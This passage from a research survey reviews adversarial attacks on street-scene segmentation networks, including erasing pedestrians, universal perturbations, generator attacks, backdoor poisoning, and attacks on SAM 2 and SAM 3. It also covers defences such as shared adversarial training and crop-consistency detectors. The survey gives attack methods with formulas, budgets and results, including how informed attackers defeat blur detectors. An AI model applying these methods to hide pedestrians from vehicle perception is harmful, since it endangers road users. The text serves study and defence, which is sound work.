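Fischer and colleagues erased the "person" class from the Cityscapes validation images. They attacked FCN-8s, an early segmentation network, which they had trained to an IoU of 55.5% on images reduced to 1024 by 512 pixels. They built each target map from the network's own prediction on the unaltered picture instead of the human annotation, as a real attacker would have to do because a new picture has no annotation.

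With a budget of about 10, the noise changed the labels of more than 85% of the person pixels and preserved those of more than 97% of the other pixels. The team also tried keeping only the noise that fell on the people. This still hid most of the person pixels at larger budgets, and it disturbed the background less. At small budgets it hid fewer, so the noise around a person evidently contributes too.

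### One pattern for every picture

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, the same four researchers, at Bosch and the University of Freiburg, looked for a universal perturbation. It was not obvious that one existed, because noise that changes one pixel's label also affects the labels around it, as with neighbouring landmarks, and the same pattern has to work despite this conflict in thousands of different pictures.

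The team again attacked FCN-8s, this time with an IoU of 64.8%. To erase pedestrians, they built a target map for every training image, using the same nearest-label rule as for single pictures. Let $P$ be the set of pixels that the network labels as person, and $\hat{y}_i$ its label for pixel $i$. The target label is

$$t_i=\begin{cases}\hat{y}_i & \text{if } i \text{ is outside } P\\ \hat{y}_{n(i)} & \text{if } i \text{ is in } P\end{cases}$$

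where $n(i)$ is the pixel outside $P$ that lies closest to $i$. Suppose a pedestrian fills a rectangle 20 pixels wide and 60 high, with a parked car on the left and a building on the right. A pixel halfway up and five columns in from the left edge is closest to the car, so its target label is car. Its counterpart on the right becomes building, and the pixels at the feet take the label of the ground. The neighbouring regions thus grow inwards until they meet in the middle of the figure.

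The next difficulty is that pedestrians are small. The figure in the example has 1,200 pixels, or 0.23% of the 524,288 in the image. If every pixel counts equally, 99.77% of the loss terms concern the background, and the attack mostly protects the background. The team therefore gave the two groups different weights:

$$L_\omega=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\omega\sum_{i\in P}\ell_i+(1-\omega)\sum_{i\notin P}\ell_i\Big)$$

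Here $N$ is the number of pixels, and $\ell_i$ is the network's negative log-probability for the target label at pixel $i$. All pixels count equally at $\omega=0.5$, and the background does not count at $\omega=1$.

The table gives the pedestrian's share of the total weight in the example, then the team's results on the validation images at a budget of 10.

| ω | Weight on a 20 by 60 pedestrian | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background preserved |
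|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.23% | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 2.0% | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 18.5% | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 69.6% | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 95.8% | 92% | 86% |

A value of 0.9999 looks extreme, but in this example it only reverses the original imbalance. The team used it for their main results.

Weighting alone does not stop the attack from optimizing pixels that already have their target label. Suppose the network gives the target label a probability of 0.9 at each background pixel but only 0.01 at each pedestrian pixel. The loss is then 0.105 per background pixel and 4.6 per pedestrian pixel, but the background has so many more pixels that its unweighted total is about 55,100, compared with about 5,500 for the pedestrian. The attack could therefore reduce the loss a great deal by making correct labels more certain, even if the noise this requires keeps the pedestrian visible.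 To prevent this, the team set a pixel's loss to zero whenever the probability of its target label was above 0.75.

To make the pattern universal, the team averaged the gradient over all $m$ training images before each step:

$$\Xi^{k+1}=\text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\Xi^{k}-\alpha\,\text{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L_\omega\big(f(x_j+\Xi^{k}),t_j\big)\Big)\Big)$$

$\Xi$ is the shared pattern, and $\text{clip}_\varepsilon$ limits each of its values to the budget. With 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians and 60 steps, finding the pattern takes about 100,000 gradient computations, which the attacker does only once.

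A noise pattern as large as the image has almost 1.6 million adjustable values, enough to fit the quirks of 1,700 pictures. The team therefore optimised a 512-by-512-pixel tile and repeated it side by side, which halves the number of values and forces the same noise to work in both halves of the image. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrian pixels in new pictures but preserved less of the background.

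### How completely the pedestrians vanished

Results at four budgets show where the universal pattern falls short:

| Budget ε | Pedestrian pixels hidden, training images | Pedestrian pixels hidden, validation images | Background preserved, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 93% | 81% | 85% |
| 10 | 100% | 92% | 86% |
| 20 | 100% | 93% | 87% |

At a budget of 2, the noise is too weak to hide most pedestrians, even in the pictures used to compute it. At 10, it hides practically all of them in those pictures, and the remaining failures occur in new pictures that the noise does not fit. Raising the budget from 10 to 20 gains only one percentage point. Using more training pictures does help, and the attacker needs no human annotations for them.

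Preserving 86% of the background still leaves a large area altered. In the example image, the other 14% is about 73,000 pixels, or sixty times the area of the pedestrian. The team found that the altered maps looked uneven and would probably make a person suspicious on closer inspection. Noise computed separately for each image came close to achieving both goals perfectly, so the uneven background results largely from using one pattern for every image.

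The 92% figure also counts pixels, not people. If the noise hides 92% of a 1,200-pixel pedestrian, 96 pixels keep the person label. Software that looks for people in the map might discard those pixels if they are scattered, but could still detect the person if they form a solid patch the size of a head. The average doesn't show how often each case occurs. Whether a car would fail to brake also depends on its other sensors and on the software that uses the map.

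### Replacing the whole scene

For whole-scene replacement, the team set the annotation of one street in Mönchengladbach as the target for every Cityscapes image. Because the target never changed, they used the unweighted loss, all 2,975 training images and a full-sized pattern without tiles. A person looking at the altered pictures would still see the original streets, but the network's output matched the Mönchengladbach map at 60.9% of pixels in the validation images at a budget of 2, 80.3% at 5, 91.0% at 10 and 96.3% at 20.

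Even two unrelated segmentation maps agree at many pixels, because most Cityscapes frames have road at the bottom and buildings or trees at the sides. The 60.9% match at the smallest budget therefore probably overstates the effect of the noise. To reach 91%, the attack must also have reproduced much of what distinguishes the chosen street from others.

The noise pattern resembles the target. At a budget of 20, the team could see the layout of the Mönchengladbach street in the noise without magnifying it, with horizontal and vertical lines where the buildings and fences belong. The network returned nearly the same map when given the pattern without any photograph. The team suggests that the attack exploits a useful ability these networks learn, recognising objects even at low contrast, so faint outlines of a false building can outweigh the strong outlines of the real scene.

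*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) reproduced the result with a different method. Instead of optimising the noise directly, it trains a second network, a generator, to produce the noise. The generator can make either one universal pattern or a new one for each picture. With the same network architecture and the same target street, these shares of pixels matched on the validation images:

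| Method | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal pattern, direct optimisation | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |
| Universal pattern, generator | 79.5% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| New pattern for each picture, generator | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.2% |

Two quite different methods gave almost the same figures for a universal pattern, so the result does not depend on one optimisation method. The generator also weakens the argument that noise made for individual pictures takes too long to compute for live video. The faster of two generator designs needed 133 milliseconds per picture on a graphics card of the time, or between seven and eight pictures a second.

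### Other cameras, other networks

The universal noise from Cityscapes also worked unchanged on CamVid, another collection of road scenes, when tested on the same network. The pedestrian-hiding noise hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background, while the whole-scene noise produced a 78% match with the chosen street.

The whole-scene noise disrupted PSPNet, a different and more accurate segmentation network, but did not make it output the street scene the attacker had chosen. When the team added the noise to PSPNet's input, the network's mIoU against the true labels fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, slightly below the roughly 10% that Cordts and colleagues measured for a baseline that ignores the image. The overlap between PSPNet's output and the chosen scene was only 9.5%. The team did not test pedestrian-erasing noise on PSPNet, so it is unknown whether that attack would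 still work.

Newer methods have made the damage transfer much better to other networks. Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, computed noise for individual Cityscapes pictures on one network and tested it on nine, including the original. Their attacks average the gradient over randomly altered copies of the picture, for example resized or with blocks shuffled, so that the noise depends less on one network. This was already common against classifiers but often failed against segmentation. Liang and Pun found that it failed because the attack moved parts of the picture without moving the labels in the same way, and so compared pixels with the wrong labels. The same mistake might explain why random resizing weakened Landmark Breaker's attack on face landmarks, if the heatmaps used for comparison stayed in their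 original positions.

Liang and Pun's best attack, with a budget of 10 and noise computed on DeepLabV3, lowered the average mIoU of the nine networks from 66.2% to 6.6%. PSPNet fell to 1.5%, while DPT, a transformer, fell only to 19.3%. SegPGD, an established segmentation attack, lowered the average to 31.7%. All of these attacks were untargeted. For a targeted attack, Liang and Pun chose a simple map of eight blocks, raised the budget to 16, took 200 steps instead of ten, and used the weights of the network under attack. Even then, the attacks almost completely failed unless the labels moved with the picture.

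The 2017 team also said their method was not a physical-world attack, because it requires precise control over the digital image. Besides a printed patch, a semi-transparent sticker on the camera lens might get around this requirement by adding the same pattern to every picture. But the sticker would be out of focus, so it could hardly add noise that varies from pixel to pixel.

### Training a network against universal noise

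Three of the four researchers then worked on a defence. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, started from the fact that a universal pattern is a weaker weapon than fresh noise for each picture. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over all pictures, a network's losses obey

$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(x)]\;\le\;\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\,[L(x+\delta)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\big[\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta)\big]$$

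The left term is the ordinary loss, the middle term is the loss under the worst universal pattern, and the right term is the loss when the attacker can choose new noise for every picture. The middle term is at least as large as the left because the attacker could choose a pattern of zeros. The right term is at least as large as the middle because the attacker could still use the same noise for every picture.

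Ordinary adversarial training computes new noise for every training picture, which prepares the network for the attacker on the right. It usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures somewhat. Computing a true universal pattern at every training step would take far too long. As a compromise, shared adversarial training divides each batch of pictures into groups and computes one pattern per group. Larger groups bring the training closer to the middle term with almost no extra computation. The Cityscapes experiments used groups of five.

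They tested FCN-8s against the same Mönchengladbach target and looked for the smallest budget at which 95% of pixels matched it. They also measured the budget at which untargeted universal noise made 95% of pixels wrong. A network is more robust if the attack needs a higher budget.

| Training | IoU on clean images | Universal noise, chosen street | Universal noise, any error | Noise per picture, chosen street |
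|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.3% | 19.9 | 8.5 | about 3 |
| Adversarial | about 45% | 62.5 | 25 | 11 |
| Shared adversarial | about 45% | 111.7 | 47.8 | 5.9 |

Shared training increased the noise strength needed for a universal pattern more than fivefold. A change of 111.7 is almost half the full colour range, and at that strength the false street dominates the photograph, so the attack is obvious to any person or program that inspects the frames. Visible noise could still work in a car where nothing checks the camera's signal.

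The defence is much weaker against noise made for one picture. It failed at a budget of 5.9, below the 10 that the earlier team considered hard to notice, while ordinary adversarial training withstood noise up to 11. Mummadi and colleagues' explanation is that noise made for a known picture can both add features of the false scene and soften real edges, such as those of a windowsill. A universal pattern can only add features, because the positions of the real edges aren't known when it is made. Shared training therefore teaches the network to resist added features but does little about weakened ones.

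All of these budgets are upper limits on the network's robustness, since a better attack might succeed with less noise. The universal results come from only 16 test pictures. Both kinds of training also lowered the network's already modest IoU by about four points.

### Newer attacks on street-scene networks

Much of the later work with added noise aims to destroy the segmentation rather than replace it with a chosen one. *PB-UAP* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) computes universal patterns that push the network's output away from both the true labels and its original prediction. The patterns also change broad, smooth features of the picture, because a segmentation network can use the surroundings to correct fine noise. At a budget of 10, they reduced the mIoU of six network variants on Cityscapes from 56–65% to 3–9%. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* had already reduced FCN-8s to 4.0%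 at the same budget in 2017, so the main change since then is that the attack has been shown on more networks.

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024) used the two original attacks, replacing the whole scene and erasing people, among others, on five more accurate Cityscapes networks, two of them transformers. They tried to detect the attacks from the network's uncertainty at each pixel, measured by entropy, which is 0 when the network is certain of one class and 1 when it considers all classes equally likely. Across all attacks and networks, the best detection accuracy averaged 89.4%. This figure includes crude attacks such as FGSM, and they note that attacks with a realistic target map are generally harder to detect. The detector also has to remain secret, since an attacker who knew it could try to keep the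 entropy normal.

Backdoor research still aims to erase chosen objects. *ConSeg* (2025) makes a network label riders as road on Cityscapes and people as sidewalk on BDD100K, another driving dataset. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) includes such erasures in a wider set of backdoor attacks and gives the example of a vehicle labeled as road. These attacks use street scenes, but they require access to the network's training rather than its input.

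### Promptable models

The best-known recent attacks that make objects vanish target a different kind of segmenter, Meta's promptable video model SAM 2. A user marks an object in the first frame with a point or a box, and the model outlines it in later frames without naming its class. SAM 2 also keeps a memory of recent frames, which makes it harder to attack than the original SAM. DarkSAM, an earlier universal attack, reduced SAM's performance by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%.

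In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed a universal pattern against SAM 2, added to every frame. The pattern pushes the model towards labelling the marked object as background, changes the features the model extracts from each frame, and makes consecutive frames look different from each other, so that the model's memory becomes misleading. They computed the pattern with prompts placed at random across the picture, since the attacker doesn't know what the user will mark.

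With a noise budget of 10, the attack reduced the mIoU of the smallest SAM 2 model to 37.0%, 42.5% and 33.7% on three video collections. Without added noise, SAM 2 averages more than 76%. The strongest older attacks, adapted to the same task, left the mIoU at 42.6%, 52.3% and 50.8%. The paper's title overstates this result, because an average overlap of more than a third means that many objects remain at least partly outlined. The three collections, YouTube-VOS, DAVIS and MOSE, contain general video rather than street-scene benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues say it is unclear whether their noise would transfer to other kinds of segmentation models, so the result is weak evidence about a car's segmenter.

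SAM 3 accepts a short phrase such as "red car" and outlines everything in the picture that fits it. It estimates the probability that any matching object is present, then multiplies the score of every candidate outline by that probability. If a candidate scores 0.9 and the presence probability is also 0.9, the product is 0.81, and the outline passes the usual threshold of 0.5. If the presence probability drops to 0.5, the product is 0.45, and the outline disappears. Because the same probability multiplies every score, lowering it can remove all matching objects at once.

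Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, used this design in a universal attack computed from just 100 pictures. Targeting the presence probability alone barely worked, so they also attacked the candidate scores, the shape of the outlines and the underlying image features. At a budget of 8, the attack cut average precision, which is higher when a model finds the right objects and outlines them accurately, from 59.4% to 18.7% across five collections of general pictures, none of them a street-scene benchmark. At a budget of 4, average precision fell only to 56.7%.

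The noise also reduced the average precision of the updated SAM 3.1 from 45.8% to 13.7%, although Wang and colleagues had not used that model's weights. The two models are closely related and share the same presence mechanism, so this is an easier test than the move from FCN-8s to PSPNet. The attack suppresses whatever the user asks for. It has no term for hiding pedestrians while keeping the cars and the road, the harder goal that the 2017 work achieved on street scenes.

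## Can an attacker add, move or redraw objects in the segmentation?

An attacker who has a network's weights can add, move and redraw objects in the segmentation of digital images, though not equally well. By 2018, researchers could replace the whole segmentation map with almost any other they chose, and had made street-scene networks output a cartoon character, lettering and a road without cars. Adding a false pedestrian or moving a real one without changing the rest of the map is harder. Chen and colleagues made the most detailed attempt. Their attack produced the intended label on 69–91% of the targeted pixels when adding people and 56–68% when moving them.

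### Drawing shapes

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* introduced the method behind several of these attacks, dense adversary generation (DAG). The attacker shuffles the list of classes for each picture and uses the result to give every pixel a wrong label. Every dog pixel should become train, say, and every person pixel sofa. The attack then minimises

$$L=\sum_{n\in A}\big[f_{l_n}(x)-f_{l'_n}(x)\big]$$

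$l_n$ is the correct label of pixel $n$, $l'_n$ is the assigned wrong label, and $f$ is the network's raw score for a class. $A$ is the active set, the pixels that the network still labels correctly. If a pixel's correct label is dog and its assigned label is train, scores of 7 for dog and 2 for train add 5 to the loss, and each step pushes the dog score down and the train score up. The pixel leaves the active set once any other class outscores dog, even if that class isn't train.

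DAG sets no fixed limit on the total noise. The attacker scales each step so that the largest change to any pixel is half a level on the 0 to 255 scale, and stops after at most 200 steps. The noise stays faint because most attacks finish early. Against FCN-VGG, attacks took 54 steps on average, and the typical change to a pixel was less than one level.

DAG lowered this network's mIoU from 65.5% to 4.1% on 736 general photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection. Shuffling the rows and columns of the noise left the mIoU at 65.5%, so the damage comes from the noise's arrangement rather than its strength.

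An attacker can make a network output a segmentation map of their choice, not just random wrong labels. The team made networks output the letters "ICCV" and the digits "2017", written in pixels labelled as bus, and also drew circles, squares and stripes. They also added two noise patterns to the same photograph, so that one network returned "ICCV" and another returned "2017". This works because each pattern hardly affects the other network. Noise computed on FCN-VGG lowered the mIoU of FCN-Alex, a smaller network, only from 48.0% to 46.2%. These are individual examples, so they show that such control is possible but not how often it works.

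### A cartoon character on the road

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, produced such maps for street scenes from Cityscapes and the driving dataset BDD100K. They attacked two networks, DRN and DLA, using DAG and a second method, Houdini, whose loss combines the network's confidence with the task's performance measure. Their variant of DAG keeps targeting a pixel until the network gives it the assigned label, which suits an attacker who wants a particular segmentation.

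Their targets included the cartoon character Hello Kitty, the text "ECCV 2018", a single class for the whole image, and 19 vertical strips with one class each. For BDD100K, they also used a real driving scene without cars. The network then outputs that same scene for every picture, as with the Mönchengladbach street, but here the attacker computes new noise for each picture.

In the Hello Kitty tests, the network under attack gave at least 96% of pixels the intended label. No training image for a street-scene network has a layout like this, so what the network has learned about streets evidently does not limit what an attacker can make it output. The cartoon also avoids most of the chance agreement with the true map that inflated the Mönchengladbach results. Xiao and colleagues ruled out such agreement completely with another target, made by shifting every correct label to a different class.

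The attacks barely transferred between models. The team trained three copies of DRN that differed only in their random starting weights, and noise that made one copy output Hello Kitty rarely worked on the others. Untargeted attacks can transfer between similar models. In the DAG experiments, noise computed on FCN-VGG cut mIoU from 67.1% to 16.4% on a version of that network trained on slightly more pictures.

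### Comparing overlapping crops

Xiao and colleagues found a way to detect these attacks. A segmentation network uses a pixel's surroundings to choose its label, and on a clean picture it usually chooses the same label when part of those surroundings is missing. Exceptions lie mostly along the edges of objects. On an attacked picture, the labels change much more often from one crop to another. The detector works as follows:

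1. Cut a random square of 512 by 512 pixels from the image.
2. Cut a second square, shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in each direction.
3. Run the network on each square separately.
4. Compare the two sets of labels in the area where the squares overlap, using mIoU as the measure of agreement.
5. Repeat for $K$ pairs of squares and average the results.

$$c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{mIoU}\big(O_1^{k},\,O_2^{k}\big)$$

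$O_1^k$ and $O_2^k$ are the two predictions for the overlap in pair $k$. If $c$ falls below a threshold set on clean pictures, the detector reports an attack.

The team compared this with a simpler check, which blurs the picture and measures how much the segmentation changes. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector gives a random attacked picture a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows results for Houdini attacks on BDD100K pictures that made DRN output the road without cars.

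| Detector | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, attacker knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Slight blur | 99% | 46% |
| Medium blur | 100% | 1% |
| Strong blur | 100% | 0% |
| One pair of crops | 99% | 89% |
| 5 pairs | 100% | 100% |
| 50 pairs | 100% | 99% |

Both checks catch an attacker who does not know about them. To beat the blur check, an informed attacker puts a blurring layer in front of the network and computes the gradients through both. The check's AUC then falls to 0%, meaning that every attacked picture looks more consistent than every clean one. The crop check, using 50 pairs of fixed-size crops, still had an AUC of 99% or 100% against informed attackers in nearly all tests, and 93% in the worst.

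To fool the crop check, the noise has to produce the false labels in whichever crops the detector picks. On a full Cityscapes image of 2048 by 1024 pixels, the detector can choose from more than 600 million pairs of crops. The informed attacker in these tests picked new random crops at every step and adjusted the noise to bring both the crops and the whole image closer to the target segmentation. With 50 crops, each step needs 51 gradient computations instead of one, and noise that works in one crop may fail in the next. Xiao and colleagues think the attack fails because the crops are random.

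They allowed this attacker about 300 steps, three times the usual number, and an average change of about 15 levels, beyond which the noise becomes very visible. An attacker with more steps might do better. They also didn't test universal noise, which might survive cropping better because it already has to work on thousands of pictures.

A detector with an AUC near 100% can still raise false alarms. For one set of tests on BDD100K, the team chose a threshold that let at least 95% of clean pictures pass. At a 5% false alarm rate, a camera recording 30 frames a second would produce one or two false alarms every second. Checking 50 pairs also takes as much computation as segmenting 12 or 13 whole Cityscapes images, because the model must segment 100 crops, each an eighth of an image. Checking five pairs takes little more computation than segmenting one image and worked nearly as well.

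All the targets in these tests replaced most or all of the segmentation map. A single false pedestrian should be much harder to detect this way. Each overlap covers only about a tenth of a Cityscapes image, so most overlaps would not include the pedestrian, and the average over all pairs would hardly change.

### Leaving the rest of the scene alone

An attack that makes the segmentation map of a street look like Hello Kitty can be detected without a crop check, because any program that expects road at the bottom of the picture could reject the map. Even a plausible false street soon stops matching the view from a moving car. Chen and colleagues note that many earlier attacks damaged the output so badly that an observer could easily spot them.

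People walk in and out of view all the time, so a map with one pedestrian more or fewer looks normal. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed must leave the rest of the map unchanged. Chen and colleagues call such attacks "semantically stealthy" and tested three kinds: removing people, moving them and adding false ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on the perception systems of automated vehicles, similarly lists hiding, appearance and "move-in, move-out" attacks.

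### A generator that edits the map

Instead of optimising noise for each picture, Chen and colleagues trained a second network, a generator, to produce it. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* had used a generator to replace the whole scene. Here the generator has to look at the picture and change only some of the labels. Each round of training has these steps:

1. The network under attack segments the clean picture.
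2. The attacker edits this map. To erase people, each person pixel takes the class that the network ranked second. To add people, the attacker pastes in a person-shaped outline from elsewhere. To move them, the attacker does both.
3. The generator receives the picture and outputs noise, limited to a budget of 10.
4. The network under attack segments the picture with the noise added, and the loss compares the result with the edited map.
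5. The gradients pass back through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and update the generator.

After training, the generator needs one pass per picture and no gradients.

The generator also has a second output, the regulariser, which shares most of its layers and learns to segment the clean picture correctly. The total loss is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{attack}}+0.01\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ measures the distance from the edited map and $L_{\text{reg}}$ the regulariser's errors against human annotations. Chen and colleagues reason that a generator needs to know where the objects are if it is to change some labels and protect the others. Without the regulariser, the share of person pixels that vanished fell from 74.7% to 62.9% on Cityscapes, from 66.6% to 54.9% on BDD100K and from 68.4% to 60.0% on Mapillary Vistas, a third collection of street scenes. It clearly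 helps to change labels. The test does not include the preserved rate, so whether it also protects the other labels, as intended, remains unproven.

### Adding was easiest, moving hardest

The main experiment attacked FCNs trained on each of the three datasets. The people to erase included riders as well as pedestrians. Each cell gives the share of targeted pixels that changed as planned, then the share of other pixels that kept their labels.

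| Dataset | Vanish | Add | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 74.7% / 91.4% | 91.3% / 92.8% | 67.7% / 88.7% |
| BDD100K | 66.6% / 97.1% | 68.7% / 92.5% | 66.5% / 90.6% |
| Mapillary | 68.4% / 96.4% | 78.7% / 88.6% | 56.1% / 85.4% |

Adding people changed more of the targeted pixels than erasing them on every dataset, though only by two percentage points on BDD100K. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attack can ignore the context when it adds a person, but has to blend an erased person into it. However, *SegTrans* (2025), a method for making attacks transfer between segmentation networks, is based on the observation that these networks use context to correct mislabeled objects, which should work against a lone false pedestrian. A false object that does not fit may also disturb the labels around it. Adding people preserved less of the scene than erasing them on BDD100K and Mapillary,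 but slightly more on Cityscapes.

On Cityscapes and Mapillary, moving a person has a clearly lower success rate than either erasing or adding one. Combining the two tasks therefore makes the attack harder, probably because both must be done within the same small limit on noise. In one example, the segmentation map showed three false people while parts of the real ones remained visible.

None of these attacks is very stealthy yet. At the 1024 by 512 pixels used here, a preserved rate of 91.4% means that about 45,000 background pixels change label, roughly 37 times the area of a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 60 high. On Cityscapes, the generator also hid a smaller share of person pixels than either the per-picture noise or the universal pattern of 2017 at a similar budget, though the comparison is rough because the networks and target labels differed. One likely reason for the gap is that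 the generator's loss counts every pixel equally, whereas the universal attack gave the few pedestrian pixels far more weight.

Another reason is that the generator in the table is small, with about 4% as many parameters as the network it attacks. A generator with twice as many parameters as that network made 96.3% of person pixels vanish on Cityscapes, and one with 0.3% as many made 60.6% vanish. Chen and colleagues give no separate preserved rate for the large generator, so it may have reached 96.3% by damaging more of the scene.

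### Other datasets and other networks

The large generator also worked on networks trained on other data. When Chen and colleagues trained it against a Cityscapes network, its success rate was 95.4% against a BDD100K network and 93.0% against a Mapillary one. All three networks had the same FCN-8s design, and the team tested only vanishing attacks.

They then tried all three goals on two versions of DeepLabV3+, a more accurate segmentation network. One version extracts features with MobileNet, a small network, and the other with the much deeper ResNet-101.

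| Generator trained against | Tested on | Vanish | Add | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet version | MobileNet version | 84.4% | 87.4% | 80.9% |
| MobileNet version | ResNet version | 89.2% | 90.7% | 83.4% |
| ResNet version | MobileNet version | 85.5% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| ResNet version | ResNet version | 89.9% | 96.8% | 84.8% |

These results seem to contradict Xiao and colleagues' finding that targeted noise barely transfers even between copies of one network. A generator's noise has to work on thousands of pictures, so it may depend less on one network's quirks than noise optimised for a single picture. The two versions of DeepLabV3+ also share part of their design.

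However, the table gives only a single "overall success" rate, which does not separate changed pixels from preserved ones. If the rate counts all pixels together, an attack that did nothing would score more than 99% on a picture with one small pedestrian, because almost every pixel is supposed to stay the same. The MobileNet generator also scored higher on the ResNet version than on the network it was trained to attack. The table is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can add or move people without having the target network's weights.

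### Adding and relabelling objects since 2025

Recent attacks that alter only the input have mostly had aims other than editing a street scene, such as producing Liang and Pun's eight-block map. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a physical patch whose effect changes when a trigger appears. In dataset tests, its success rates on segmentation were above 80%.

Backdoor attacks, which require poisoned training data, have come closer to adding and relabelling chosen objects. In *ConSeg*, the trigger can be an ordinary object, such as a motorbike. When one is in the scene, the network labels cars as road, with a success rate of about 94%. Motorbikes that looked different from the original trigger worked just as well, including some from another dataset.

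*Poisoning the Pixels* compares four kinds of relabelling on BDD100K, using a small semi-transparent shape as the trigger. Across three networks, turning road into car had success rates of 96% to 98%, compared with 91% to 94% for turning cars into people, cars into road or sidewalk into road. Adding objects was again the easiest goal, even though this attack works very differently from a generator.

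The researchers chose these pairs of classes because the network's internal features for them are similar, and the attack did much worse on other pairs. With road as the false label, its success rate was 94% for cars but only 75% for pedestrians, 41% for riders and 1% for trains. Moving the trigger from the centre of a car to a random place outside it reduced the success rate for turning cars into road from 94% to 70%, but the rate for turning cars into people fell only from 94% to 90%.

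## Can a natural-looking edit, such as glasses or an extra car, achieve the same goals?

Semantic edits have achieved these goals only in part so far. A semantic edit is a change that means something to humans, such as glasses on a face or another car on a road. In 2019, *SemanticAdv* used digitally added glasses to move a detector's eye landmarks about two thirds of the way to false positions, and to push most of the landmarks in a central region out of it. It also made a street-scene network miss one pedestrian and mistake a cyclist for a pedestrian, but only in two example pictures. All of these attacks used the network's weights. Newer attacks make edits with diffusion models, but the most detailed ones target road-map models and laser scanners.

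### Mixing two versions of a picture

SemanticAdv relies on an image editor, a network that redraws a picture with one attribute changed. For faces, the team used an editor called StarGAN and retrained it on celebrity photographs resized to 112 by 112 pixels. They chose 17 attributes that leave a person's identity intact, most of them to do with hair colour and expression. The editor has two halves. An encoder turns the picture into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describes its content, and a decoder draws a picture from such a grid. The attack runs as follows:

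1. Encode the picture with its true attributes.
2. Encode it again with one attribute changed, for example with glasses.
3. Mix the two feature maps and decode the mixture into a picture.
4. Run the network under attack on this picture and compute the loss.
5. Adjust the mixing proportions to lower the loss, and repeat from step 3.

The mixture is

$$f^{*}=\beta\odot f_{\text{original}}+(1-\beta)\odot f_{\text{edited}}$$

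where $\beta$ contains a separate proportion between 0 and 1 for every number in the feature map, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If a feature is 2 in the original and 6 in the edited version, a proportion of 0.75 gives 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. When every proportion is 0, the decoder draws the finished edit.

The separate proportions are essential. The team also tried a single proportion for the whole attribute, which can only make the glasses fainter or stronger. Against one face recognition network, this worked in 0.08% of attempts, compared with 100% for separate proportions. The finished edits fooled four such networks at most 0.31% of the time, even when success required only one of the 17 edits to work. The attack's success therefore comes from the optimised pattern of proportions rather than from the glasses themselves.

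This pattern leaves the attacker a lot of freedom. In the street-scene version, the feature map has 16 by 16 positions with 1,024 numbers each, or 262,144 proportions in all. The picture itself, at 256 by 256 pixels, has only 196,608 colour values. Two restrictions keep the result plausible. Each feature has to stay between its original and its edited value, and a smoothness term penalises proportions that differ between neighbouring positions $p$ and $q$:

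$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\sum_{p,q\ \text{adjacent}}\lVert\beta_p-\beta_q\rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ measures the distance from the attacker's goal. For landmarks, the team set $\lambda$ to 0.01 and ran up to 2,000 steps.

SemanticAdv reports a test of whether its edits look natural, in which 77 people saw an original picture and an attacked one for two seconds and chose the one that looked more reasonable. If the two were equally convincing, people would choose the attacked picture half the time. They chose it in 39% of trials for SemanticAdv's attack and in 30% for a standard attack that adds noise. These pictures came from the strictest attacks on face recognition. The team did not run the same test on the landmark or street-scene pictures, so the evidence that those look natural is a few examples.

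### The Houdini loss

For landmarks and segmentation, SemanticAdv uses the loss from *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017), which addresses the difficulty of using gradients to optimize the score an attacker cares about. The usual score for body pose counts each joint as right or wrong, and mIoU counts pixels. A tiny change to the picture usually leaves these counts unchanged, so they have no useful gradient. Attackers therefore tend to use the network's training loss instead, although lowering it may have little effect on the score.

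Houdini multiplies the score by a factor that does have a gradient:

$$L_H=P_{\gamma\sim N(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,t)-g(x,\hat{y})<\gamma\,\big]\cdot\ell(\hat{y},t)$$

Here $t$ is the output the attacker wants, $\hat{y}$ is the network's current output, and $g$ is the network's score for each. The term $\ell$ is the task's own measure of error, and $\gamma$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Suppose the current output scores 3 and the target scores 1. The target's score minus the current output's is −2, and the probability that $\gamma$ exceeds −2 is 0.98. If the attack narrows the gap to 0.5, the probability falls to 0.69. Once the target has the highest score, it becomes the output, $\ell$ drops to zero, and the attack has succeeded.

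The gradient raises the target's score and lowers the current output's, with a strength proportional to $e^{-\text{gap}^2/2}$. It is about 6.5 times as strong at a gap of 0.5 as at a gap of 2, and almost zero at a very large gap. SemanticAdv prints the two scores in the opposite order. Minimising the formula as printed would lower the target's score, so the order is probably a misprint.

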